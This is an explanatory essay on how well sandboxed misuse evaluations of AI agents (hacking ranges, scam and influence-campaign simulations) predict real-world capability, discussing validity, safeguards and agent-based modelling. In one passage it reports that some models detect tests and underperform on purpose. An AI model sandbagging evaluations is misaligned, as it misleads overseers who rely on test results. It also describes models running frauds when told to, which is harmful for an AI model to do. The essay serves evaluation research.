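# How well sandboxed misuse evaluations of AI agents predict real-world operational capability

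## What a sandboxed misuse evaluation is, and what it leaves out

A sandboxed misuse evaluation tests how far an AI agent could carry out, or help with, a harmful task at a person's direction. The tasks are mostly hacking, fraud and political influence campaigns. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can act without touching real systems. AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI run these tests, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, companies and governments base decisions about releasing a model partly on the results.

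A release decision concerns an agent's operational capability outside the sandbox, meaning its ability to reach a harmful goal against real targets, with their defences, within a stated budget. The evaluation yields only a score, and how well that score predicts operational capability depends first on what the test contains.

### Agents, scaffolds and sandboxes

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software called a scaffold lets it act over many steps. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. The scaffold also supplies tools, such as a command line and a browser, and some form of memory. Scaffolds differ in quality. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside researchers using their own scaffolds have reportedly drawn more hacking ability from some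 models than pre-release tests had found. An evaluation score therefore measures the combined performance of a model and its scaffold.

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a common way to build the sandbox. The model runs outside it, as does Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, which sends in the commands the model requests. Evaluators choose which tools the agent has, how hard it is to break out onto the host machine, and what it can reach over the network. These settings isolate the agent for safety, but they also affect its score. An agent without internet access cannot look up a published attack technique or download a program that any real intruder would have.

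### One evaluation from start to finish

Cybench is a set of 39 capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) from four hacking competitions. A CTF is a self-contained security puzzle that the player solves by finding a hidden string, called the flag. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes how such a test runs.

The agent's goal is to break the program or cipher in the task and submit the flag. It has a command line, the Python programming language and a tool for submitting answers. In a typical run it might list the files, read the code, guess at a weakness, write a script to exploit it, read the error message and try again. It can submit up to three answers. Evaluators often also cap the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives a limit of 50 million tokens per run on the harder CTFs.

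A program scores each run by checking whether the submitted text contains the flag, so no human judge is needed. Because the same agent can succeed once and fail the next time, the evaluators run every task three times, calculate the share of successful runs for each task, and average those shares over all tasks. Suppose an agent solves 20 tasks in every run, solves six in one run out of three, and never solves the other 13. Its score is (20 + 6 × 1/3) / 39, or about 56%.

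Three runs is a small sample. Chance can affect results more on longer tasks, and *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated networks, found high variance between runs of the same system.

### From question sets to simulated people

The simplest evaluations are sets of questions. SecQA and CyberBench, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists among the current sets, test what a model knows about security. They take few resources to run, but a model may describe an attack correctly and still fail to carry it out. Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) require the agent to act, but each one tests a narrow skill and, unlike a real target, is guaranteed to have a solution.

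A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an agent can attempt a multi-step attack. In AISI's range The Last Ones, the agent must complete a chain of 32 steps to steal data from a company's internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes scoring runs by nine milestones, so that a run that stalls halfway still yields information. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. A 95% interval for that success rate is roughly 11% to 60%.

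Evaluators can also place a copy of real software in the sandbox. In CyberGym, a benchmark that Bengio and colleagues describe, the agent must find an input that triggers a known vulnerability in a real program. The code is real, but the program's owner, users and security staff are absent. The order of realism is therefore loose, because a range has a more lifelike network than CyberGym but less lifelike software.

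In fraud evaluations, a second model usually plays the target. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested ten models on a common marketplace scam in which a seller gives away furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The seller's instructions set the goal of obtaining $70 and never use the word "scam". The same model plays the buyer, with one of four personalities from credulous to guarded. A conversation ends when the buyer produces a marker for paying in advance, paying on delivery or walking away, or after 12 turns. Squire ran 30 conversations per model and personality, 1,200 in total, and the buyer paid in advance in 737 (61%). Two human coders checked samples of the labels and largely confirmed them. The study is good evidence that many models will run the scam when told to, but because no human played a buyer, it is weak evidence about how many people would fall for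 it.

To test influence campaigns, a sandbox has to simulate an audience. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) used a simulated social platform with 50 accounts, all played by language models. Ten were campaigners and 40 were ordinary users, half of whom were sympathetic to the campaign's politics. Only the campaigners knew a certain hashtag at the start, so its later spread could measure their success. Such a platform is an agent-based model, a simulation in which many actors follow rules and produce an aggregate result. *IO Factory* (2026) records more of the process, including which account saw which message and what changed afterwards.

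As agents improve, sandboxed tests need increasingly elaborate environments to stay informative. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) makes this point about tests in coding, research and customer service.

### Why evaluators do not simply use real targets

Breaking into a company's computers without permission and defrauding strangers are crimes in most countries. Bengio and colleagues explain that even studying how AI could assist with biological or chemical weapons risks breaching national security laws or international treaties, so researchers often use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

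Even with permission from a target's owner, an agent that can run any command may damage systems it was not meant to touch. AISI names accidental damage to infrastructure as the main current concern for its sandboxes. Experiments that manipulate people in realistic settings also raise ethical objections.

Studying real-world misuse instead is also difficult. Governments often classify what they know about other states' use of AI. Serious attacks are rare compared with the thousands of runs a laboratory can produce in a week, and analysts can seldom say with confidence from incident reports what part an AI system played.

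### Three substitutions

Evaluators replace the real target with a simulated one, the real operator with a test harness, and real harm with a recorded flag. In a hypothetical example, an agent attacks a simulated firm of twelve machines and tries to open the payroll file, which contains a flag. It succeeds in six runs out of ten. That score measures success in the simulation, but the evaluator wants to know how often a criminal gang with the same agent and budget could rob real firms of that size.

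The target is a simulated firm where nobody watches the logs. If staff at a real firm would have noticed and stopped four of the six successful runs, the true success rate is 20%. This is a realistic worry because AISI acknowledges that its ranges lack active defenders and that the agent is not penalized for setting off alerts. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added a defending AI agent to two simulated networks. The attacker captured none of 15 machines in one network and 45% fewer machines than before in the other. The defender ran on a leading model, so an ordinary firm should not expect the same protection.

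A simulated target can also be harder to break into than a real one. The invented firm has one designed way in, without the forgotten servers and reused passwords that give attackers other ways into a real firm. Criminals can also choose among many victims. If the agent had a 5% chance of breaking into any one firm, and the attempts were independent, a gang that tried 50 firms would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of breaking into at least one.

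In tests with simulated people, the rules of the conversation matter as much as the people's personalities. In Squire's test, the model Kimi gave the guarded buyer an invented phone number in 16 conversations and received the money in all 16. A real buyer could have called the number, but the test's rules allowed no calls.

The harness replaces the person who would direct the agent. Suppose three of the four failed runs ended with the agent repeating the same mistyped command. A human operator would have corrected it in a minute, and the success rate would have been 90%. A time or step limit can also cut off a promising attempt, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists such limits among the common threats to generalising from a test. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, add that the evaluator's scaffold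 is only one of many an attacker might build, and may not be the best.

But a harness can also make misuse easier than it would be in practice. It may start the agent inside the network, with working tools and a model stripped of its safeguards (the refusals, filters and account monitoring that limit harmful use of a released model). Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports results with and without safeguards for a test in which models had to plan and run an influence campaign alone. Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards and training in place, but without the safeguards, two models completed more than half. Which result is relevant depends on whether the operator can get around the safeguards.

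The flag is also only a proxy for real harm. In the invented test, six runs reached it by opening the payroll file. A real thief must still move the data out unnoticed and find a buyer, and some of the six would fail at that stage. An agent that seized the firm's backup server but never opened the payroll file would score zero, although a real intruder in that position could halt the business. Other tests use similar proxies, such as a payment marker for money or the spread of a hashtag among simulated users for changed votes.

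An evaluator cannot tell from the 60% which of these corrections is largest, or even whether together they would raise or lower the figure.

### Four kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) treats it as the foundation for all other kinds of validity. Squire's scam test measures willingness. Grok obtained no payment in 120 conversations because it refused every time, which is a correct result for willingness but doesn't measure its skill at fraud. Measuring skill requires a different test, such as OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one model acts as a con artist and another has $100 to spend.

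Internal validity is the degree to which a score reflects the agent's ability in the test rather than flaws in the test. For example, players often publish their solutions to old capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. If the agent's model was trained on one of these solutions, the agent may recall the answer, and the evaluator will record a skill that the agent never used.

External validity is how well a result holds for targets, actors and conditions outside the test. Some evaluations give the agent a program's source code and ask it to find weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that results from these evaluations do not reliably hold when the attacker cannot see the code.

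Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a later or separate real outcome. Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, is a cautionary case. Several studies had found that language models write effective phishing emails, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. They suspect that writing the emails was never what limited attackers, but acknowledge that criminals may just have been slow to adopt the tools. The second explanation has since gained support. Bengio and colleagues judge it very likely that AI contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfake fraud in 2024 and 2025. Because the number of attacks depends on criminals' choices as well as the models' capability, it is a poor measure of capability alone.

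An evaluation's realism does not determine its predictive validity. A plain quiz would predict well if agents with higher marks also did better against real targets, and an elaborate simulated network could predict badly. Establishing predictive validity requires outcome data, meaning records of what happened when agents or their users acted on real targets or real people.

### Errors in both directions

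Bengio and colleagues find that, across AI in general, systems often do well in controlled settings but worse in practice. They call this difference an "evaluation gap". In one of their examples, an agent wrote working code that still needed much human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. That example applies poorly to crime, because an intruder doesn't need tidy documentation and many failed attempts may matter little if one succeeds.

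On cyber attacks specifically, the report describes errors in both directions. Scores are too high when a model has trained on the test material, and too low when the agent fails at something a human partner would easily handle or when elicitation falls short. Elicitation is the evaluators' effort to bring out the agent's best performance through prompts, tools, scaffold and compute. Models can also distinguish tests from real use more often than before, and in experiments some have underperformed when tested. The report's account of what AI can do dates from early 2026 and has aged quickly, but none of these sources of error depends on a particular level of ability. The report does not estimate how large the errors are.

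Estimates of that sort are rare. One comes from Seshadri and colleagues, who compared simulated customers with real ones on retail customer service tasks. According to Caban's summary, an agent's success rate shifted by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The figures may not carry over to misuse tests, where a model may be simulating a fraud victim rather than a shopper. But if errors in those tests also change direction with difficulty, no single correction factor will convert sandbox scores into real-world ones.

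## Deciding what the score should predict

Whether a sandbox score needs correcting depends on what someone uses it to claim. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs. This is strong evidence that the model can carry out a long attack on a network without defenders, but weak evidence about how often it would succeed against real firms. Evaluators therefore need to specify the claim before they can judge whether a cyber range gives valid support for it.

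### Five claims from one score

People use a single score to support at least five claims, each of which needs different evidence: that an attack is possible, how often it succeeds, which of two systems is stronger, how fast capability is growing, and whether a system has crossed a danger threshold.

One success is enough to show that an attack is possible, provided the evaluator checks how the agent achieved it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models taking over a simulated network that had stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route in. But according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The runs therefore show that a takeover is possible from inside such a network,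 but they don't demonstrate a break-in from outside.

Estimating a success rate requires both repeated runs and a sample of targets. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on one network. A 95% interval for its success rate on that network is roughly 76% to 100%, but this covers only chance variation between runs. All 12 runs could have exploited the same unusual weakness, in which case the success rate on another network might be far lower. An estimate for real firms needs results from many networks that resemble theirs.

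Comparing two systems is less demanding, because an error that affects both equally doesn't change the comparison. A range without defenders overstates every agent's capability, but this distorts the comparison only if defenders would have hindered one agent more than the other. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the outside company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85%. On evading detection, they scored 52% and 51%. A range without defenders tests the first skill but not the second, so GPT-6 Astra's advantage could be smaller against a monitored target. Perfect scores also hide differences. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6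 Astra.

To measure growth, evaluators need a series of models, tasks that stay hard enough for the newest models, and the same token limit throughout. AISI uses a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long human experts would take. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. Three months later its estimate was 4.7 months, for 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The earlier estimate implies about 2.8-fold growth in a year and the later one about 5.9-fold, so even a one-year forecast depends heavily on which months the evaluator includes.

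Forecasts for particular tests have also failed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. A trend in one group of models does not necessarily hold for another. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading models by less than in 2025, but warned that this did not predict whether they would repeat the latest jumps.

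A threshold claim needs a definition that the developer wrote before the test, evidence for every term in that definition, and a rule for what to do when the evidence is incomplete, as it usually is.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

An agent can do a task if it succeeds under even one set of conditions. The claim that it cannot is therefore true only if it would fail with every scaffold, prompt and budget that an attacker might plausibly use, which is more than any evaluator can test.

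An agent can fail every attempt by chance at a task it is able to do. If it succeeds in 10% of attempts, it will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10). An agent may also fail because its token budget is too small. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per run on its ranges. Performance was still rising at that limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it.

A failure can also come from a part of the test that has little to do with the claim. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the office-computing sections, so the result was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version later solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a secondary news report.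 Because Anthropic had updated the model in between, this does not prove that the earlier version could have done it with more help, but it does show that a finding that a model cannot do something can soon be out of date.

Evaluators can make a negative claim stronger by making the test easier. If an agent fails with no safeguards, a large budget, a good scaffold and the first half of the attack done for it, a real attacker with less help will probably fail too. AISI plans something similar for the next version of Zero Energy, with one starting position outside the network and another inside. Comparing results from the two should show whether an agent that fails from outside lacks the skill to get in or the skill to continue once inside.

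AISI describes the Zero Energy results as minimum capabilities, which is right for what the models can do under the test's conditions, since better scaffolding or a human partner could only add to it. But real defences could lower the success rate, so the results do not set a minimum for success against real organisations. For example, twelve successes out of twelve do not mean that the model would beat at least three-quarters of the firms it attacked.

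### Writing out the target quantity

A prediction about operational capability becomes definite when it has the form of a conditional probability:

P(success | model, safeguards, operator skill, budget, type of target, defence)

The vertical bar means "given". The model includes its scaffold, the budget covers money and time as well as tokens, and the type of target includes the access the attacker starts with. "Success" needs its own definition. Changing any of these terms changes the quantity, and a sandbox score estimates it for only one combination.

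The claim "this model could help criminals break into small businesses" is too vague to be a useful prediction, because almost any result would be compatible with it. "Could" might mean once in a thousand attempts, "help" might mean correcting the spelling in an email, and "small businesses" includes both dental practices and software companies. The table compares the conditions of the Zero Energy test with those of an invented claim that someone could check.

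| Term | Zero Energy test | Testable claim about small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6.2 Astra with AISI's scaffold | The released model with a public scaffold |
| Safeguards | Off | On |
| Operator | None after the start | An IT worker with no hacking experience |
| Budget | Median of $168 and 15.4 hours | At most $500 and five days |
| Target | One small simulated network, entered from inside | Firms with 20 to 100 staff, starting from one stolen password |
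| Defence | Automatic protection, nobody responding | Automatic protection, no security staff |
| Success | Recovering one administrator's password hash | Administrator control of the firm's network |
| Prediction | None about other networks | Success at 20% of firms or more |

To test the claim in the last column, the evaluator could recruit 50 such firms that agree to an attack and write down the prediction beforehand. If the operator succeeds at 3 of the 50, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 16%, and the prediction is wrong. If the operator succeeds at 20, the interval runs from about 28% to 54%, which supports the prediction. A result of 12 would be inconclusive. Firms that volunteer may take security more seriously than others, in which case the trial would understate the danger.

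Even a correct prediction would not show that the model helped, because the operator might have done as well with ordinary hacking tools. Measuring uplift requires a second trial without the model, at comparable firms. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend baselines of this kind for the same reason.

### Task success is not risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda object more generally to inferring danger from scores. Risk assessment involves identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. Building a benchmark involves choosing a hazard, and running it measures how reliably the model performs the task, which is only part of what determines frequency. The score doesn't measure the other factors that affect frequency, or the consequences.

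The rest of the frequency estimate depends on whether attackers adopt the tool. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect they will if it cuts costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. Consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it enables people who could not attack before. A benchmark can also measure the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write clumsy emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing a model's emails are would reward a skill scammers do not want.

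Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried the approach on a modest form of misuse, in which an attacker asks a chatbot routine technical questions. The test contained 100 neutrally worded prompts, such as one asking for help searching a computer's running processes for passwords and access keys. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90% to 99% of the prompts and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. Despite the high compliance, they rated the risk as moderate because the answers sped up known techniques without greatly lowering costs or enabling a novice to complete an attack.

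Those models are now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The reasoning is less dated, but the "moderate" rating depends on the two researchers' judgement about adoption and impact, for which they had no measurements. Nobody has checked either the rating or the scores it was meant to improve on against outcomes.

They also discuss the main objection to their position, which is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will take up, so broad tracking of what models can do provides an early warning. They answer that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. But they thereby accept that capability matters, and their own case study supports this, because they say that a freely available model with much higher accuracy would concern them more.

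A simple calculation shows why both sides have a point. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the loss from each success. With 1,000 attempts, a 2% success rate and a loss of $50,000 per success, expected harm is $1 million. An AI model that raises the success rate to 4% doubles it. If the better odds also attract another 1,000 attempts, expected harm is $4 million. An evaluator therefore needs the success probability, but also needs the number of attempts, which that probability can affect, and the loss from each success. Numerical risk models are meant to supply these other terms.

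### Choosing tasks from recorded attacks

If a score is to predict something about real attacks, its tasks should come from what real attackers do. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) developed a way to choose such tasks. They started from over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had collected from more than 20 countries, and from databases of other incidents.

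From these they selected seven typical attack chains, favouring attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The seven are phishing, malware, overwhelming a service with traffic (denial of service), exploiting previously unknown software flaws, intercepting communications, inserting commands into a website's database queries and planting malicious code in web pages.

The team then divided each chain into stages, from researching the victim to achieving the final goal, and looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers a lot of time, money or skill. It drew on investigations of real breaches and on experts who estimated how demanding each stage had been, relative to the others, in past cases. An AI system changes little by making an easy stage easier, but it could bring an attack within reach of many more people by removing a bottleneck.

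Finally, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 challenges that exercised the bottleneck skills from a private library, which reduces the chance that a model had seen the answers in training. In early 2025 an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50. Its success rate was highest on operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), at 40%, and only 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The team noted that existing evaluations gave much attention to exploitation and often overlooked evasion.

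This selection makes the tasks more relevant, but it does not establish that the scores predict anything. The records can include only attempts that Google detected, and attackers who used other models or escaped notice may work differently. The records also reflect what people tried with the AI of the time. A stage that nobody tried to automate with a weak model may become an obvious use for a strong one. The framework aims to measure how far AI lowers an attacker's costs, but the main results are the shares of challenges solved, and it takes further judgement to infer from these how much money AI would save in a real attack.

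The team concluded overall that the model lacked the skills to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. This claim about what the model cannot do is based on runs of at most 30 commands each. A higher limit might have turned some failures into successes, though probably not enough to make the model dangerous.

### How evaluators word their findings

AISI's statement about Mythos Preview is a good example of a bounded claim. AISI says the model is at least capable of attacking, on its own, "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has gained access to the network. The sentence specifies the operator, the type of target, the defence and the starting position. "At least" makes it a claim about what is possible, and AISI adds that it cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. AISI gives no success rate for real firms, and the evidence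 could not have supported one.

AISI worded its later finding on Zero Energy similarly, claiming that the models can "autonomously compromise a simulated, hardened enterprise network with no known attack path". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then had to turn this finding into advice. Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the NCSC, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or show that a model could evade a capable security team, Infosecurity Magazine reported. He still urged organisations to strengthen their defences, and noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones. His advice is sound even on limited evidence, because fixing known flaws quickly and keeping tested backups are worthwhile whether the model's real success rate is 5% or 50%.

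OpenAI's statements on GPT-6 Astra serve a different purpose, because they determine which safeguards the company must apply. Its Preparedness Framework is the policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. A model meets the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyber security if it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels and build working exploits for them in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

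In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. That wording puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold, which makes sense when failures are poor evidence of inability. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model meets the threshold and described some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI assembled 20 more recent ones in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. While working on them, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

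This is stronger evidence than a puzzle score because the software was real and some of the flaws were new. But the published examples do not cover every term of the definition. They involve a handful of systems, while the threshold requires "many", and the post does not specify how much the experts guided the work. None of the examples is a complete attack on a defended organisation, which the second route to the threshold requires. The benchmark results also reflect Daybreak Blue, an access level for defensive security work, rather than the version most customers use, so they cover only one setting of the safeguards term and do not show what an ordinary account holder could do.

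Irregular judged that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI, because the targets may have differed in difficulty. AISI used "hardened" for a network where no staff responded to alerts, so the word covers at least two quite different values of the defence term. That ambiguity may be tolerable when deciding whether to add safeguards, because an unnecessary restriction does less harm than a missed danger. But to forecast results against real targets, the evaluator would have to replace "hardened" with a list of the protections in place and the people watching.

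## Checking a simulated world by the methods of agent-based modelling

A list of a target's protections and the people who monitor it describes the world a sandbox should simulate. Evaluators must then check whether the sandbox behaves like that world. Social scientists, economists and ecologists have worked on the same problem for decades with agent-based models (ABMs), which simulate many interacting actors. Their methods matter most for tests of influence campaigns and fraud, where the simulated part of the world is mostly people.

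### How modellers check a simulation

The simulation researcher Robert Sargent distinguished checks on a model's concept, code and data from checks on its output, which test what he called operational validity. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) quotes his definition, under which a model is operationally valid if its output has "the accuracy required for the model's intended purpose" across the conditions it is meant to cover. A simulated marketplace could therefore be accurate enough to show which of two agents is better at fraud but far too crude to estimate how much money either would steal.

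Suppose a modeller builds such a marketplace, in which fraudsters write to buyers. The modeller first checks the concept. If real buyers can look up a seller's name and the simulated ones cannot, the model lacks something that affects the result. The modeller next checks that the program does what the concept says. Larooij and Törnberg report that researchers could almost never replicate older agent-based models, and that some findings turned out to come from software bugs. The modeller then checks the input data, such as how many buyers there are and how often strangers contact them.

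The mechanisms are the rules by which a buyer decides whether to pay. Larooij and Törnberg cite the economists Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta for the complaint that modellers have often chosen such rules because they seemed sensible. A better method is to test each rule separately where possible, for example by showing people the same messages in an experiment, and only then compare the output of the whole simulation with records from a real marketplace.

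### Why one matching result proves little

A simulation can produce the right output for the wrong reason, because different mechanisms can lead to the same observed result. Modellers call this equifinality.

Suppose that 20% of real buyers pay a fraudster who contacts them once, and that two simulations both reproduce this figure. In the first, 20% of buyers always pay and the rest never do. In the second, every buyer has a 20% chance of paying each time a fraudster writes. An AI agent can send more messages at almost no cost. If it keeps writing to the buyers who refuse, up to five messages each, the total share who pay stays at 20% in the first simulation but rises to 67% (1 − 0.8^5) in the second. An evaluator who had checked only the first contact could not tell which forecast to use.

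Records of real scams can distinguish between the versions. If hardly anyone who refuses once pays later, the first version is closer to the truth. The ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues developed this approach, called pattern-oriented modelling. The modeller collects several patterns from the real system, preferably at different scales, and keeps only the mechanisms that reproduce all of them.

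Checking a simulation against more patterns can make a wrong mechanism much less likely to pass by luck. If it has a 30% chance of matching any one pattern, it has a 0.8% chance of matching four (0.3^4), provided the patterns are independent. Some patterns aren't. If every victim loses $70, the number of victims determines the total stolen, so a simulation that matches one will match the other. The calculation also assumes that the modeller tried only a few mechanisms, because out of 100 wrong ones, about one would match all four patterns by chance.

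### What carries over to a misuse evaluation

Every actor in an agent-based model represents a person or an organisation, whereas the agent tested in a misuse evaluation is the real system. The language model that deceives a simulated buyer could also deceive a real one, so its behaviour doesn't need to be checked for realism, provided that its scaffold, instructions and safeguards match those a criminal would have. All the checks still apply to its world and its victims, which are simulated.

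| Check | Simulated social platform | Simulated fraud victim |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Whether the feed selects posts as a real platform does | Whether the victim can phone the seller, search online or ask a friend |
| Code | Whether posts that nobody saw leave everyone's opinions unchanged | Whether the program counts a payment only when the victim agreed to pay |
| Input data | How much the most active users post | The age and experience of the people fraudsters contact |
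| Mechanisms | How far repeated messages shift people's views | Which warning signs lead people to refuse |
| Output | The reach of past campaigns | The share of people who paid in past scams, at first and later contacts |

A modeller of a housing market can do the last check by comparing the output with past prices, but an evaluator usually has no record of how often the tested agent succeeds against real people, since that is what the test is supposed to predict. The evaluator can still check how the simulated world behaves when nobody attacks it, and how it responds to a reconstruction of a campaign or scam that humans once ran. The second check is more informative, because a simulated platform may behave realistically on an ordinary day but respond unrealistically to a coordinated campaign.

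A tested agent also searches for whatever works. An unrealistic detail in a rarely used part of a conventional ABM may have little effect on the average, but a capable agent can find such a detail and build its whole strategy on it. Kimi, for example, used an invented phone number that Squire's simulated buyer could not call. Evaluators therefore have to read how the agent succeeded and ask whether the same step would work outside the simulation.

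Some sandboxes also use a language model to generate the environment's responses, such as a web page or the output of a command. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these simulated environments. It separates accuracy at a single step from consistency over many steps, a distinction that matters for long attacks. It cites a study in which such simulators predicted about 99% of single steps correctly in highly structured text environments. If errors were independent, a 50-step run at that rate would have a 61% chance of containing no errors (0.99^50).

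### How much checking simulations usually get

Before 2023, the actors in most agent-based models followed simple rules. Since then, many researchers have used language models to play the actors, which makes the conversations much more lifelike. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how 35 such studies, found in searches up to March 2025, had validated their simulations. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable. Some used a language model to make that judgement. Most of the studies drew their conclusions from a single run, and none did a sensitivity analysis to show how much the results depended on the chosen settings.

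Larooij and Törnberg also criticise the more rigorous studies for checking the wrong things. Researchers often simulate a social platform to learn how a change in its feed would affect users, then validate the simulation by measuring how closely the wording of its posts matches that of real ones. The feed's effects depend on who reacts to whom, and when, so similar wording is nearly irrelevant.

Larooij and Törnberg want evidence that a simulation captures the real mechanism, whereas Sargent's definition requires only sufficiently accurate output. Accurate output may be enough for a forecast under familiar conditions, even if the reasons for it are wrong. Misuse evaluations need the stricter standard because they usually concern unfamiliar conditions, such as a campaign with a thousand AI-run accounts, where a wrong mechanism can ruin the forecast even if the simulation fitted all the earlier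 data.

They conclude more broadly that language models may make validation harder. A model's reasons for an answer are obscure, it may play members of social groups as stereotypes, and it may have been trained on text about the result that the simulation is supposed to produce. They add that a simulation containing such models is too complicated to serve as a simple thought experiment. This last objection has little force against misuse evaluations, which don't aim to explain society, but the others apply in full.

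Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) took this criticism into account when they simulated the market for AI benchmarks in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, and they tested their model against Sargent's framework. Language models play only the organisations that make strategic decisions, while fixed rules determine consumer behaviour and benchmark scores. A second version replaces the language models with rules too, which helps show where a result comes from. They still present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and say that some outcomes follow partly from how they defined the model.

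### Two simulated influence campaigns

The system in *IO Factory* runs a campaign in ten phases, which include studying the audience, writing narratives, posting, amplifying and adapting. In the main experiments, 10,000 simulated civilians shared a platform with 1,000 campaign accounts guided by a hidden manager. The researchers paired every run with a baseline that had the same civilians and rules but no campaign. They ran 13 pairs for each of two designs, one in which the campaign aimed to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and one in which it aimed to lower trust in public institutions.

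A post can change a civilian's opinion only if the platform shows it to that person and the program selects the encounter for measurement. A language model then rates the post, and a fixed rule moves the opinion, which lies on a scale from 0 to 10, by

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is how persuasive the post is, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, u is a weight for that individual, r is a discount for repeated exposure, λ is how easily opinions on the topic change, d is the direction of the message and γ is the rating model's confidence. If p and τ are both 0.5, λ is 0.1, γ is 0.8 and u and r are 1, one hostile post lowers the opinion by 0.02.

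The campaigns moved average opinion in the intended direction by 0.132 points on eating insects, 0.130 on Russia and 0.336 on public institutions, relative to the baselines. All three effects were statistically significant, which is good evidence that the campaign accounts caused the change inside the simulation. The results don't measure the size of the effect on real people, because the simulated size depends on numbers the researchers chose, such as λ. Doubling λ would double the effect of every post.

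The rule also allows equifinality, because only the product of its factors affects the result. A version with trust of 0.5 and λ of 0.1 behaves exactly like one with trust of 0.25 and λ of 0.2. Suppose the platform then adds a warning label that cuts trust in the campaign accounts to 0.1. Each post would keep 20% of its effect in the first version and 40% in the second. Separate data on trust could show which forecast to believe, since data on how far a past campaign moved opinion would fit both versions equally well.

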